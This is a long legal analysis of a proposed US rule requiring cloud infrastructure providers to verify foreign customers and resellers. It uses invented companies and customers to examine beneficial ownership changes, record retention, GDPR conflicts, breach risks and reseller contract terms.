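A year later Dana retires, and Kestrel buys back her 40 percent and cancels the shares. Of every 100 shares, 60 remain. Omar's 30 are now half of the company, and Claire and Rohan, with 15 shares each, now own exactly 25 percent each. Although neither has bought any shares, both have become foreign beneficial owners, so the account would come under the rule.

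Section 7.302(f) would require a CIP to include risk-based procedures for making customers report new beneficial owners and for periodically rechecking their information. The certification form describes the reporting more broadly, as covering any change in a customer's ownership, including the removal of a beneficial owner. The broader version would work better for Kestrel, because its managers would probably remember to report that Dana had left but might not realize that her departure had pushed two other people over the threshold.

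The text does not specify how often a provider must recheck customers. Under a risk-based approach, Lakeside might recheck a customer with forty dedicated servers every year, and a customer with one small server only when something seemed wrong.

The drafting also leaves a gap, because the reporting and rechecking requirements are in the part of the subpart that does not apply to American accounts. Read literally, the proposed rule would not require Lakeside to ask Kestrel about new owners while the account was exempt. Yet in the preamble the Department assumes that the duty to verify begins when a US customer adds a foreign beneficial owner or resells part of the account to a foreign person. Lakeside could close the gap by using its terms of service to require every customer to report ownership changes, but that would add another obligation for Americans.

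A customer's status can also change when its ownership does not. The Korean student might graduate, go home to Busan and keep her server running. She would then be a foreign customer because she was no longer located in the United States, even though she had not added an owner or resold anything. Lakeside could see that she now logged in from Busan, but an American on a long trip might log in from there too. The Department raised a narrower version of this problem when it asked whether providers should have to request identifying information again when a foreign person logs in to an account that has been inactive for more than two years.

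### Customers who already have accounts

Suppose a final rule takes effect when Lakeside has 30,000 customers, 6,000 of them foreign. It is unclear whether Lakeside would have to check them.

Order 13984 suggests that the rule would cover existing accounts, because Trump asked for standards for both the opening of accounts and the "maintenance of an existing Account". The Department's preamble also refers to collecting information from "all covered existing and prospective customers". But the proposed text repeatedly refers to a "potential" customer, and Lakeside cannot obtain the minimum list in advance for an account it opened years ago.

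Other parts of the text make more sense if existing customers are covered. A "customer" includes anyone who contracts with a provider to "maintain" an account, and providers would have to report on the certification form how many accounts belong to foreign customers whose identity they have not verified. The form isn't conclusive, though, because such accounts could also arise under the new rule, since a provider may let a customer start using an account before it has finished checking the customer's identity.

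Lawyers have described the proposal's customer coverage differently. JD Supra's *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* and a similar summary on Mondaq describe a program that covers current and prospective customers. Gibson Dunn describes the minimum list as information providers collect from potential foreign customers before opening an account. Given the wording of the order, the Department probably intended to include existing customers, but it would need to add that to the text, with a deadline.

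If the final rule left out existing accounts, an attacker who had opened one under a false name before the rule took effect could keep it, and attackers would have a reason to buy old accounts. If the rule included them, Lakeside would first have to find out which of its 30,000 customers were foreign. At the Department's estimate of 20 minutes per account, checking the 6,000 foreign customers would then take 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one employee. The Department could make the one-year compliance period more manageable by letting providers check old accounts in order of risk, beginning with the largest and those whose log-in locations don't match the address on file.

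## A customer whose identity cannot be confirmed, and the records that are kept

Lakeside Hosting would also have to decide in advance what to do about applicants it has checked and still cannot identify. Yuliia Marchenko, a fictional translator, has moved from Kharkiv in Ukraine to Kraków in Poland and wants a small server for her website. Her first name is spelled "Yuliia" in her passport but "Yuliya" on her bank card, as it was in her previous passport. The card's billing address is still in Kharkiv.

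The explanation is innocent, but Lakeside cannot tell that from the documents, because a criminal with a stolen scan of her passport and her card number could send the same ones.

### What the program should describe

Section 7.302(d)(3) of the proposed rule would require a provider's Customer Identification Program (CIP) to include procedures for cases where the provider cannot form a reasonable belief that it knows who a customer or beneficial owner is. The procedures "should describe" when to refuse an account, the terms on which a customer may use an account during identity checks, when to close or restrict the account if the checks fail, and what redress is available. The Bureau of Industry and Security left these decisions to providers.

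Lakeside might immediately refuse anyone whose passport shows signs of tampering, but question anyone whose documents merely don't match. Yuliia could respond with a scan of her previous passport and her Polish residence card. If Lakeside refused everyone whose name differs by a letter between card and passport, it would turn away many honest people from countries that don't use the Latin alphabet.

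While Lakeside waits for her answer, it could let her use the server with what the text calls "restricted permission or enhanced monitoring". For example, it could let her build her website but block email from the server and cap her traffic. Restrictions would probably do more good than monitoring. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition says providers have no way to monitor the work customers run on their servers. It mentions automated tools that compare an account's use with its past behavior, but a new customer has no past behavior to compare.

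If Yuliia never answers, Lakeside would have to decide when to close the account. The text also lets Lakeside choose other measures, such as additional monitoring, and sets no time limit. Read literally, it would let an unidentified customer keep a monitored server indefinitely. But the yearly certification would require Lakeside to give a date for shutting down each unverified account, which suggests the account must eventually close. Closing it could destroy Yuliia's website, and the text does not require Lakeside to warn her or give her time to copy her files.

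The redress provision is the vaguest of the four. It covers customers whose identity the provider could not verify and those "whose information may have been compromised". Lakeside could arguably satisfy it with an email address for complaints. The text does not entitle Yuliia to a reason for the refusal, a human review or an appeal to the Department.

Lakeside would also have little incentive to be generous. The Department values an operations manager's time at $118 an hour, so half an hour on her case would cost $59, about what a $5-a-month server brings in over a year. Lakeside would lose that revenue if it wrongly refused her, but it would risk a penalty if it accepted an impostor after a careless check.

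The proposed text offers redress only to "customers", which would exclude some victims of identity theft. Suppose an impostor had opened an account in Yuliia's name before she applied. Lakeside's file would lead investigators to her, but she would not be a customer because she never contracted with Lakeside. In the preamble, however, the Department says redress should cover fraudulent accounts, and a final rule could extend the wording to match. Lakeside could then close the account once Yuliia proved her identity, and mark the file so that investigators would know someone had stolen her name.

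### Whether she may use the server before the check is finished

Section 7.302(d)(2) would require procedures for verifying a foreign customer "prior to opening the Account". The rule's next paragraph covers the terms on which a customer may use an account while the provider is trying to verify their identity. The two provisions can be reconciled in two ways.

On the strict reading, Yuliia cannot use Lakeside's services until Lakeside has verified her. The definition of an account supports this reading because it covers any formal business relationship established to provide IaaS products. Once Yuliia is running a server under Lakeside's terms, Lakeside could hardly argue that her account has not opened yet. The provision on interim use would then matter only for accounts that are already open, for example when a company adds a foreign beneficial owner or a customer's details fail a periodic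 recheck. The preamble's reference to the terms on which a customer may "continue to have access" fits this reading.

On the permissive reading, providers normally verify a customer before opening an account, and interim use is an exception. The preamble gives this reading some support too, because it lists refusing an account "and/or additional monitoring pending attempts at verification" as possible responses. The certification form's count of unverified foreign accounts is further evidence for it, though those accounts could belong to existing customers.

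The confusion may come from the rule for US banks, which has a provision on interim use in nearly the same words. Banks may finish verifying a customer within a reasonable time after opening the account, so their interim period has a clear purpose. The Department's text includes the interim provision but does not allow the extra time.

The strict reading of the current text is the better one. The Department asked commenters whether it "should allow" providers to grant access before successful verification, which would be an odd question if the text already allowed it. A cautious provider would therefore make Yuliia wait for verification.

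It is harder to say whether the final rule should make her wait. Early access would spare honest customers a delay over a misspelled name, but an attacker who needs a server for one afternoon could finish before Lakeside had checked his documents. The Department could limit early access to servers that cannot send email or open connections to other machines. Those servers would be enough for building a website but of little use for an intrusion.

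### What goes into the file

Suppose Yuliia explains the spelling and Lakeside accepts her. Section 7.302(e)(1) would then require a record with four parts.

| Required record | Lakeside's file on Yuliia |
| --- | --- |
| All identifying information obtained from or about the customer | Both spellings of her name, her address, where she will use the server, payment details, email address, telephone number, and a growing list of IP addresses with dates and times |
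| A copy or description of any document the provider relied on | Scans of both passports and the residence card, or a note of the type, number and expiry date of each |
| The methods and results of any other checks | She entered the telephone code correctly, and her card worked, but its billing address did not match |
| How the provider resolved any substantive discrepancy | Her previous passport explained the spelling, and her residence card confirmed the move |

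The second row matters most for her privacy. Lakeside could apparently look at a scan, write down what it shows and delete the image. But the same section calls for a record of "all information obtained" during verification, which includes a passport scan. A provider worried about an audit would probably keep the image. If the Department wants a written description to be enough, it should state that in the rule.

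The text seems not to require a provider to keep a file on an applicant it refuses. It requires records on foreign customers "buying from" a provider and counts the retention period from when an account is closed or last used. If Lakeside turned Yuliia away, she would have bought nothing and would have no account. But for its yearly certification, Lakeside would have to track failed verifications and record how it resolved each one. It would also have to explain how it stops foreign customers who failed verification from opening new accounts, which it could hardly do without keeping at least some details about them. The text sets no limit on how long it could keep those details.

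### Two requests for the same file

Lakeside would have to keep the records for at least two years after it closes the account or someone last uses it. The text doesn't specify which date counts when they differ.

Suppose a final rule is in force, Yuliia last logs in on June 1, 2029, and Lakeside closes her account on September 1, 2029. The two-year period for keeping her records ends on June 1, 2031 if counted from her last log-in, or on September 1, 2031 if counted from the closure. Meanwhile, a hospital discovers that an intruder passed stolen files through her server in May 2029.

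- Investigators ask for the file on March 1, 2031, 18 months after closure. Both periods are still running, so Lakeside must have the file.
- Investigators ask on March 1, 2032, 30 months after closure. Both periods have ended, so Lakeside may have deleted the file. It may also still have it, because two years is a minimum.

A request in July 2031 would fall between the two dates, when Lakeside might or might not have been entitled to delete the file. A cautious provider would use the later date. Counting from the last log-in would also have the odd result that Lakeside could delete the file of a customer whose dormant account was still open. That may be why the Department asked about foreign customers who return to an account after more than two years.

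The rule alone would not entitle investigators to see the file, because the Stored Communications Act would still apply. The Center for Democracy & Technology, in *CDT Comments on Commerce Dept. KYC NPRM* (2024), reads the Act as requiring at least a subpoena for most of this information, and perhaps a court order for the IP addresses. The Center accepts that the record-keeping duty, unlike the AI reports, raises no legal problem under the Act. If investigators learn of the account shortly before the two years run out, they can use the Act to make Lakeside preserve the file for 90 days while they obtain the subpoena or order, and they can renew the demand once.

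The Department has preliminarily determined that law enforcement needs records kept for two years, but it gives no figures on how long investigators usually take to trace a server. It invited comment on the burden of keeping records that long and on alternatives. Two years is short for a case that comes to light late, but it is only the last part of the time Lakeside would hold the data. If Yuliia kept her server for ten years, Lakeside would apparently have to keep the IP addresses from her first month for about twelve.

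### Who may see it

Lakeside's CIP would have to include methods to keep outsiders, and employees without a need to know, from accessing the records. Encryption would be optional, since the proposed wording is "encryption and/or other methods". The proposal sets no deadline for deleting the records and does not require Lakeside to tell customers about a breach, though other laws might.

Lakeside could not share records with third parties except where the access is "otherwise consistent with this subpart or lawful". Read literally, this forbids only sharing that is already unlawful. A further exception lifts the limits when providers exchange security best practices or "other threat information". Lakeside could presumably use this exception to warn a competitor about a suspicious card number, but it might also send Yuliia's details while her case was unresolved. The Department adds in the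 preamble that such sharing must be consistent with applicable law, but the rule text does not include this requirement.

The sharing limit would probably not prevent Lakeside from giving the documents to an outside verification company either. According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, providers built their sign-up systems to take payments and send invoices, and would have to hire such companies to check identity documents. The proposed text sets no security standard specifically for verification companies.

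### The risk of a breach

The Center for Democracy & Technology argues that the rule would make providers an "attractive target" for some of the attacks it is meant to prevent. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors, makes a similar prediction in its *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service*. It adds that governments would probably order providers to hand over the data they collect.

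This argument is stronger for identity documents than for most other data. Yuliia can change a password in a minute, but she cannot change her date of birth, and replacing her passport is inconvenient and expensive. An impostor can also use stolen passport scans to pass a document check. A breach at one provider would therefore make it easier to deceive the others, including those that had protected their own records well.

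In October 2025, the online chat service Discord disclosed that an intruder had compromised an outside company handling its customer support. Discord said the intruder may have obtained images of government identity documents from about 70,000 users, which the support company had used to review appeals of decisions about users' ages. Discord said the exposed information also included some users' names, email addresses, IP addresses and limited billing details. The attackers claimed to have taken far more, which Discord disputed.

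Like Yuliia, the users in that group had failed an ordinary check and sent in documents to correct the result. A redress procedure under the proposed rule would collect documents from people in the same situation, often by the same route, since small providers are likely to handle appeals through ordinary support staff. One breach at a chat service is weak evidence of how often cloud providers would lose such files, and the largest providers are probably better at protecting data than a support contractor. But the rule would also cover small hosting companies that have never stored a copy of a passport.

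The Department's safeguards partly address this objection. Need-to-know limits would let fewer employees browse the files, and Lakeside would hold somewhat less data because the Department left national identification numbers off the minimum list. Encryption protects the data on a stolen disk but does much less against an intruder who has taken over a support worker's account, since that worker has to be able to open the documents. A clear rule allowing providers to delete images after recording what they show would have protected the people in the Discord case better than any of these measures.

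### The conflict with European data protection law

Yuliia lives in the European Union, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would protect her data if Lakeside markets its servers there. The GDPR requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it only as long as necessary. The Center for Democracy & Technology argues that the retention duty conflicts with these principles and is out of proportion to the risk, because it applies to every foreign customer, including the great majority who will never attack anyone. It asked the Department to require less data for a shorter time.

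CCIA raises a similar concern about American law. In April 2024 it counted sixteen states with comprehensive privacy laws, many of which restrict the collection and storage of personal information.

The Department had asked about both kinds of law in 2021. Some commenters wanted any rule to respect the GDPR. Others wanted a rule that would help American investigators, who they said had found it harder to get data from domain name registrars since the GDPR took effect. The Department replied that it had tried to make the proposal consistent with national and international obligations, and that these obligations either do not protect the information or are subject to "relevant exemptions", which it did not name.

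That reply is reasonably good for the state laws, which generally let a company keep data that federal law requires it to keep. It is much weaker for Europe. The GDPR protects a customer's name, home address and telephone number. It allows companies to process data to comply with a legal obligation, but only one that comes from EU law or the law of a member state, so an American regulation would not count.

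Lakeside would need another justification, most likely its "legitimate interests", which under the GDPR can include preventing fraud and securing networks. That could justify checking Yuliia's identity when she signs up, and perhaps keeping her file for a while. It is harder to justify keeping the file for two years after she has left, mainly for the benefit of another country's police. American law could therefore require Lakeside to keep a file that European law requires it to delete. The Department could reduce the conflict by shortening the period for small, low-risk accounts, or by asking the EU to agree to the arrangement.

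### People with good reason not to identify themselves

Some customers would be in danger if their identification records leaked. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition is most worried about people who live under repressive governments and rely on proxy services, file storage and similar tools for privacy. Few of them are US persons, so they would face the full checks, and a provider that could not verify them might have to refuse them service.

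An exiled journalist might run a news site on a rented server for readers in the country she fled. Her file would show her legal name, where she lives, and when and from where she logged in. If her government obtained it, by theft or through an insider, it could find her or put pressure on her relatives. Watching her bank account, the usual advice after a breach, would not protect her. She would be safest if the record never existed, but the rule would require one if she rented from a US provider.

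CCIA adds that foreign governments could demand the records that providers and their foreign resellers hold, or copy the rule and use it to identify dissidents, journalists and human rights workers. Governments could adopt such rules without an American example, but they could cite one if American companies objected.

Critics also expect some honest customers to leave. The Center for Democracy & Technology warns that foreign customers may move to less secure providers outside the United States, which could increase malicious use. The Coalition expects others to stay and give false information. Neither estimates how many would do so, and many customers already give a card and telephone number without complaint. The effect would probably be small among ordinary businesses but large among people who have reason to fear being identified.

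The Department has not replied to this objection. Its safeguards do little to address it, because they limit who may see a customer's file but don't let anyone avoid having one. The Secretary could exempt a specific type of account or customer, but only on the basis of security practices that deter abuse, not a person's need for anonymity. A final rule could add an exemption for news and human rights organizations, perhaps by letting a trusted organization vouch for a user whose name the provider never learns. Attackers would try to use that exemption too, so the Department would have to decide whom to trust.

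## A foreign company resells the provider's servers

Thermaic Cloud, an invented company in Thessaloniki, Greece, rents virtual servers in bulk from Lakeside Hosting and sells them to about 400 hotels, clinics and shipping firms. The clients pay Thermaic and call it when something breaks. Some clients don't know that an American company owns the machines, and Lakeside doesn't know who the clients are.

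Thermaic would be a foreign reseller under the proposed rule because it is not a US person and holds its account to supply IaaS products to others. If it only ran booking software for hotels on Lakeside's servers, it would be an ordinary foreign customer, since a hotel that cannot install software of its choice is not buying IaaS. Some businesses are hard to classify, such as a web studio, whose control panel might let clients install programs or only edit pages.

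The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argues that the reseller provisions would bring domain name registrars back under the rule, though the Department expressly left them out. Registrars sell names from lists kept by other companies, called registries, so they could count as resellers of the registries' services. The Department left registrars out because they supply no computing resource, and that reason seems to apply here too. But many registrars also handle domain name resolution, which the Department counts as IaaS. The Coalition asked the Department to clarify that including resolution in a registration service does not make the whole service IaaS.

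### Why the duty travels by contract

The Department could inspect and fine Lakeside, but would have great difficulty inspecting or fining Thermaic in Thessaloniki. It therefore proposed to regulate Thermaic through Lakeside, which would make a compliant CIP a condition of its contract. Thermaic would have to accept that condition or lose its servers. The Department based this requirement on an executive order that Trump has since revoked.

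If Thermaic ignored the condition, Lakeside would normally face the penalty. Section 7.309 of the proposed rule prohibits "continuing to transact" with a foreign reseller that fails to implement or maintain a CIP. The maximum civil penalty per violation is $250,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher.

Thermaic could also be liable under two provisions if it invented a CIP for Lakeside to pass on. The civil penalty covers anyone who knowingly causes a violation, and the rule prohibits false statements that reach the Department "indirectly through any other person". A fine might be hard to collect in Greece, though.

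Section 7.303 covers providers that "contract with, enable, or otherwise allow" resale, so it could apply without a formal partnership, even if Thermaic had opened an ordinary account and never mentioned its clients. Lakeside could not safely ignore 400 unrelated websites on one account, because the rule's definition of knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable. The Department may infer that awareness from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts.

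Resellers that knowingly serve criminals have the most reason to hide their clients. The US Treasury accused Funnull, a company in the Philippines, of being such a reseller. Lakeside could ask every business at sign-up whether it plans to resell, and forbid undeclared resale in its terms. The proposed rule would not specifically require either step.

### The terms Lakeside would need

Sections 7.303 and 7.304 contain most of what Lakeside would have to put in the contract.

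| Contract term | Provision behind it | What Thermaic would agree to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written program | § 7.303(b) | Write a CIP and apply it to clients who rent servers |
| Copies and changes | §§ 7.304(c) and (d), 7.305(a) | Give Lakeside the CIP before resale starts, and report important changes and any new contact person |
| Yearly information | § 7.304(e) and (f) | Supply what Lakeside needs to file a certification form on Thermaic's program |
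| Delivery on request | § 7.303(d) | Keep Lakeside's copy current, so that Lakeside can send it to the Department within ten calendar days |
| Correction | §§ 7.303(e), 7.305(a) | Fix failures that Lakeside or the Department identifies, by a set date |
| AI training reports | § 7.308(a) and (c) | Tell Lakeside within 15 calendar days of learning that a client's transaction could train a covered AI model |
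| Termination | § 7.303(e) | Accept that Lakeside may close the account if Thermaic does not correct a failure |

The deadline of ten calendar days would be easy to meet if Lakeside kept its own copy. If it first had to get the document from Thermaic and have it translated from Greek, it could easily miss the deadline. The proposal does not address language, so Lakeside would be wise to ask for an English version at the start.

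Thermaic might resent having to provide information every year more than the CIP itself. The certification form covers the number of customers and employees, the services Thermaic offers, its customer base in each country, and the number and location of its foreign beneficial owners. It also requires details of any foreign customers whose identity remains unverified. If Lakeside also sells directly to Greek hotels, Thermaic would be describing its business to a competitor every year. The rule's need-to-know limit on records might keep the figures from Lakeside's sales staff, but a confidentiality clause would be safer.

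Sections 7.303 and 7.304 do not require Thermaic to send Lakeside its clients' files. This keeps personal data in Greece, but it leaves part of the problem that the reseller duty is meant to solve. If someone attacked a hospital from a server that Thermaic rented out, a subpoena to Lakeside would produce Thermaic's name and a description of how Thermaic checks its clients. The attacker's name, if Thermaic has it, would be in Thessaloniki, and investigators would have to persuade Thermaic to hand it over or ask the Greek authorities for help.

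They would still be better off than now, since Thermaic would at least have had to make a record. Lakeside could add a clause requiring Thermaic to produce a client's file in response to a lawful demand, though European data protection law would limit what Thermaic could send.

It is also unclear how long Thermaic must keep the record. The two-year retention duty in § 7.302(e)(2) names only "U.S. IaaS providers", although the rest of that paragraph refers to customers who buy from foreign resellers. The Department probably meant the period to apply to both providers and resellers. Lakeside should state the two-year period in the contract instead of relying on a reference to the regulation.

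It is hard to tell how much of this would be new to the industry. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked commenters what identification practices American providers already require of their foreign resellers. It guessed that roughly half of providers have at least one foreign reseller but could not estimate the total number because most of these arrangements are not public.

### When the reseller's checks fail

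Suppose the Department has adopted the rule as proposed. On March 5, 2029, a security researcher sends Lakeside screenshots of Thermaic's sign-up page, which show that customers can get servers with only an email address. Thermaic's written CIP requires a passport check, so the screenshots are evidence that Thermaic has not implemented its program.

Under § 7.303(e), Lakeside would have to "take steps to close the foreign reseller account" and report any malicious activity it had discovered. However, it would have to end the relationship only if it knew that Thermaic had not corrected the failure, or if continuing "otherwise increases the risk" of malicious use. These requirements overlap awkwardly. The rule defines an account as a formal business relationship, so closing the account would also end the relationship.

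Lakeside could reconcile them by notifying Thermaic on March 6 that the account will close unless the passport check is working by March 20. It would block new clients in the meantime. If Thermaic turns the check on, verifies the clients who skipped it and removes those who don't respond, Lakeside could withdraw the notice and keep proof of the correction.

Suppose Thermaic instead replies on March 20 that passport checks drive clients away and it will not use them. Lakeside now knows that Thermaic has not corrected the failure and must end the relationship within 30 calendar days. The text does not specify when the 30 days begin:

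- If they begin when the evidence arrived on March 5, the last day is April 4.
- If they begin when Lakeside learned on March 20 that Thermaic would not correct the failure, the last day is April 19.

The later date fits the text better. If Thermaic had falsely claimed on March 20 to have fixed the problem, and Lakeside had discovered the lie on May 10, a deadline counted from March 5 would have passed before Lakeside knew it had to act. Counting from May 10 would move the deadline to June 9. A cautious provider would still try to meet the April 4 deadline, because the preamble supports the earlier date.

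The preamble is stricter in other ways. According to the preamble, a provider that receives evidence of a missing or unimplemented CIP, or of malicious activity, must end the relationship within 30 days. It does not mention correction or make this depend on whether the reseller was at fault.

This difference would matter if the researcher had instead reported that one of Thermaic's clients was sending fraudulent emails. Under the rule text, Thermaic could show good faith by promptly closing that client's server, and Lakeside could keep Thermaic as a reseller. Under the preamble, Lakeside would apparently have to drop Thermaic, and hundreds of innocent clients would lose their supplier. Any reseller with enough clients will eventually have one who misuses a server, so the preamble version would in time end most large reseller relationships. Only the rule text would have legal force, but the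 Department should still correct the preamble's description in a final rule.

The enforcement section's ban on transacting with a reseller that fails to implement a CIP includes no grace period. On a literal reading, Lakeside could be in violation while it waits for Thermaic to fix the problem, even though § 7.303(e) allows for a correction. The Department would probably not penalize a provider for following § 7.303(e), but a cross-reference would remove the doubt.

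The proposal handles AI training reports more carefully. If a foreign reseller seemed not to comply with the reporting requirements, Lakeside would notify it and ask for written proof that it had complied or corrected the problem. If the failure continued, Lakeside would suspend service until it received adequate assurances. Suspension would put nearly as much pressure on Thermaic as termination, and Lakeside could reverse it. The Department did not explain why it proposed termination for failing to identify customers but only suspension for failing to report AI training.

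Termination would also affect clients who have done nothing wrong. A clinic that rents from Thermaic might lose its appointment system because Thermaic failed to check another client's passport. The proposal makes no provision for these clients. Lakeside could take them on directly, but it would apparently have to verify all 400 before opening their accounts. At the Department's estimate of 20 minutes each, that would take about 133 hours, which is feasible within 30 days only if the clients answer promptly and Thermaic gives Lakeside their contact details. The contract should require Thermaic to provide those details.

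The Secretary of Commerce could also act against Thermaic directly, with a special measure forbidding American providers from serving it. The Secretary would first have to consult other departments and consider the effect on legitimate business, and providers would have 180 days to comply. If Lakeside acted alone on a researcher's screenshots, it would have about 30 days.

### Which paragraphs bind a reseller

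The proposed text is inconsistent about what a reseller's CIP must contain. In Section 7.302, which sets out the requirements, paragraph (b) scales the program to the provider's size and risks, (c) covers foreign resellers, (d) identity checks, (e) records, and (f) ownership changes and periodic rechecks. Three provisions on resellers apply two different sets of these paragraphs between them, and the provision on inspections applies a third set.

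| Provision | Paragraphs of § 7.302 it applies | Main consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| § 7.302(c), on foreign reseller programs | (c), (d), (e) | No duty to recheck clients |
| § 7.303(b), on what providers must require | (d), (e), (f) | Rechecks included |
| § 7.303(e), on failures and termination | "(c) through (e)" | Rechecks left out again |
| § 7.305(a), on government inspection | (b) through (f) | Rechecks included, and the program must fit the reseller's size and risks |

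The first and third rows cover the same paragraphs but work differently, since § 7.302(c) refers partly to itself.

Suppose a foreign investor buys 30 percent of a shipping firm that rents from Thermaic, and Thermaic's CIP has no procedure for learning about the purchase. The CIP would not meet § 7.303(b), and the Department could find it deficient during an inspection and set a deadline for correcting it. But the omission would not clearly count as a failure under § 7.303(e), so Lakeside might not have to begin closing Thermaic's account.

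The mismatch looks like a drafting error, because the preamble requires resellers to meet the same CIP standard as American providers. A gentler response to a smaller failure could be defended, but nothing in the preamble suggests that the Department intended one. Until the Department fixes the mismatch, Lakeside should write the contract to cover paragraphs (b) through (f), because an inspector would apply those.

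### A reseller's own resellers

Kavala Web, another invented Greek company, rents twenty servers from Thermaic and lets its own clients run software on them. Thermaic would have to identify Kavala Web and its beneficial owners. It is less clear whether anyone would have to identify Kavala Web's clients.

The preamble and the proposed text differ on who counts as a foreign reseller. In one part of the preamble, the Department describes a foreign reseller as a foreign person with an account "with a U.S. IaaS provider". Kavala Web has no such account, so it would fall outside that description. The proposed text omits those words and requires only an IaaS account set up to supply IaaS products to a third party. An account with Thermaic appears to qualify, since the rule's definition of an account doesn't specify who must supply it.

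Other parts of the text suggest that the duty continues down the chain of resellers. Section 7.303 applies to any foreign reseller of Lakeside's products, which may include Kavala Web because its clients use Lakeside's machines. The certification form for each foreign reseller must contain the same information as the provider's own form, including a list of all its foreign resellers and its procedures for making them keep a CIP. There would be little reason to require those entries from Thermaic if the duty did not reach its resellers. The reference in § 7.302(c) to its own requirements may have a similar purpose, although that paragraph gives instructions only to American providers.

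The better reading is that the rule covers Kavala Web. Otherwise, an attacker could avoid the identity check by renting from a company one step further from Lakeside, and a reseller could escape the rule by placing a second company between itself and its clients. The Department's later export-control rule on overseas data centers explicitly requires diligence on customers' customers. A final version of the cloud proposal should be equally explicit.

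Lakeside would have no contract with Kavala Web and could reach it only through Thermaic. It could require Thermaic to impose the same terms on any company that resells its servers, and to send Lakeside copies of those companies' CIPs. With several tiers, each company would have to pass information up and notices of failure down, which would make the 30-day limit hard to meet. Lakeside could avoid this by prohibiting further resale without its written consent. That would be simpler to enforce, but Kavala Web would lose its business.

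### An American reseller

Prairie Web, an invented company in Omaha, buys servers from Lakeside and sells them to farms in Nebraska and Mexico. It does the same work as Thermaic, but the rule would bind it directly because it is a US IaaS provider. Prairie Web would need its own CIP, file its own certification and face any penalties itself. Lakeside would have no duty under § 7.303 to collect Prairie Web's CIP or to end their reseller relationship if Prairie Web failed to follow one.

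To reduce the burden, the Department would let Prairie Web "reference, use, or adopt" Lakeside's CIP if Lakeside agreed. This option is limited to a company that is "only a reseller", so Prairie Web might lose it if it bought a few servers of its own.

American resellers that adopted the document would still be responsible to the Department for establishing who their customers are and verifying the foreign ones. If Lakeside's CIP relied on software that reads passport chips, Prairie Web would need access to that software too. Lakeside's CIP might also assume that customers sign up online, while Prairie Web sells mostly by telephone, and the rule would require procedures suited to how accounts are opened. The parties would also need to settle what happens if the Department finds a weakness in Lakeside's CIP, since Prairie Web would have the same weakness.

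It is unclear whether Thermaic could also adopt Lakeside's CIP. The rule text refers to "any IaaS provider" that only resells, but the preamble offers the option only to US resellers. In practice the difference may be small, because Lakeside could give Thermaic its CIP as a model. Thermaic would then have to change the parts that do not suit Greece, such as any reliance on American credit bureaus.

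### Industry's objections

American trade associations objected in 2024 to the contracts, to the demands on foreign companies and to the business they expected to lose.

SIIA (2024), an association of software and information companies, argues that existing contracts probably do not allow for the new duties, so providers would have to renegotiate them, which would disrupt business. It bases this mainly on the AI training reports, which would require customers to disclose confidential details about their models. The identification duties involve less sensitive information, but Lakeside would still need new terms on correction and termination.

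The Department anticipated some of this work and expected to give providers up to a year. A provider that can change its standard terms by giving notice could probably do the work in that time. A large reseller with a negotiated multi-year contract might refuse new terms or demand a lower price in return.

The Department's cost estimate is weak. It assumes that each provider would need 120 hours of a manager's time and 10 hours of a lawyer's to educate its foreign resellers, a one-time cost of $15,730. That figure is the same for a provider with one foreign reseller and a provider with 500. The estimate also leaves out what Thermaic would spend, because those costs would fall on a foreign company. Thermaic would probably pass some of them on to Lakeside by bargaining harder over the price.

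BSA (2024), a software industry group whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, objects to the duty to judge a reseller's good faith. It argues that providers cannot see inside a reseller's systems and have no clear way to assess whether a relationship increases the risk of misuse. It asks the Department to drop the duty to close accounts when a reseller does not make good-faith efforts.

The objection is only partly convincing. Lakeside would not have to watch Thermaic constantly to apply that test, because its duty to act begins when it receives evidence. It could also obtain evidence under the contract, such as a sample of verification records with the names removed. Without the good-faith test, a reseller could run a faultless CIP and knowingly rent servers to criminals who had passed its checks.

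BSA's argument about risk is stronger, because almost any reseller relationship makes misuse slightly more likely, and § 7.303(e) sets no threshold for the increase. The Department could limit the risk criterion to substantial increases that the provider knows about. It could also require providers to make "all reasonable efforts" to have resellers comply, the standard it proposed for AI training reports, instead of requiring them to "ensure" compliance.

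Lakeside might avoid the problem by asking the Secretary to exempt it from the identification duties for Thermaic, on the ground that Thermaic has an effective program against abuse. Only Lakeside could apply, and the exemption would not cover AI training reports. CCIA objects that the Secretary could revoke an exemption at any time without notice, an appeal or a grace period. This is a serious flaw for resellers, because if the Secretary revoked the exemption, Lakeside would immediately be doing business with a foreign reseller that had no CIP, which the enforcement section prohibits.

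The objections based on foreign law are stronger for Thermaic than for Lakeside. In comments for the US Chamber of Commerce, Voci (2024) warns that European regulators already distrust American access to data held by cloud companies, and that new identification duties could threaten the agreement that lets personal data flow from the EU to the United States. The Department could reply that Thermaic's client files would stay in Greece.

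But Thermaic would have to collect and keep those files, and it is fully subject to the GDPR. Like Lakeside, it would have to rely on a legitimate interest in the data, because its contract would not count as a legal obligation under the GDPR. If the Greek data protection authority ordered it to delete files after six months, Thermaic would have to disobey the authority or risk losing its supplier. The proposal has no exception for this case.

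CCIA warned that foreign governments could demand identification records. That risk is greater with resellers, which would have to collect the records even when the customer uses servers outside the United States. A local reseller is easier for its government to pressure than a company in America. In a country that persecutes dissidents, requiring the reseller to keep identity files could therefore do more harm than requiring Lakeside to keep them.

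The remaining objection is that resellers would change suppliers. In *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*, Friedman (2024) reported Amazon's warning that the rule could push customers toward foreign providers or less secure computers on their own premises. Voci adds that Chinese cloud companies are already selling below cost in emerging markets to gain customers. Thermaic could put its next client on a German company's servers without asking for a passport, and its hotels would probably not notice. Leaving would be much harder for a reseller that has built its products around one American company's database and security tools, so providers of simple virtual servers would probably bear most of the loss.

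Voci proposes limiting the identification duties to customers from "countries of concern", or at least exempting customers from allies and trading partners. That could exempt Thermaic's Greek clients, since Greece belongs to NATO. It would also reduce the conflict with European law. But if Lakeside could stop requiring a CIP because Thermaic is Greek, an attacker from anywhere could rent servers through Thermaic's website. The exemption would have to depend on where Thermaic's clients are, so Thermaic would still need a way to check their location.

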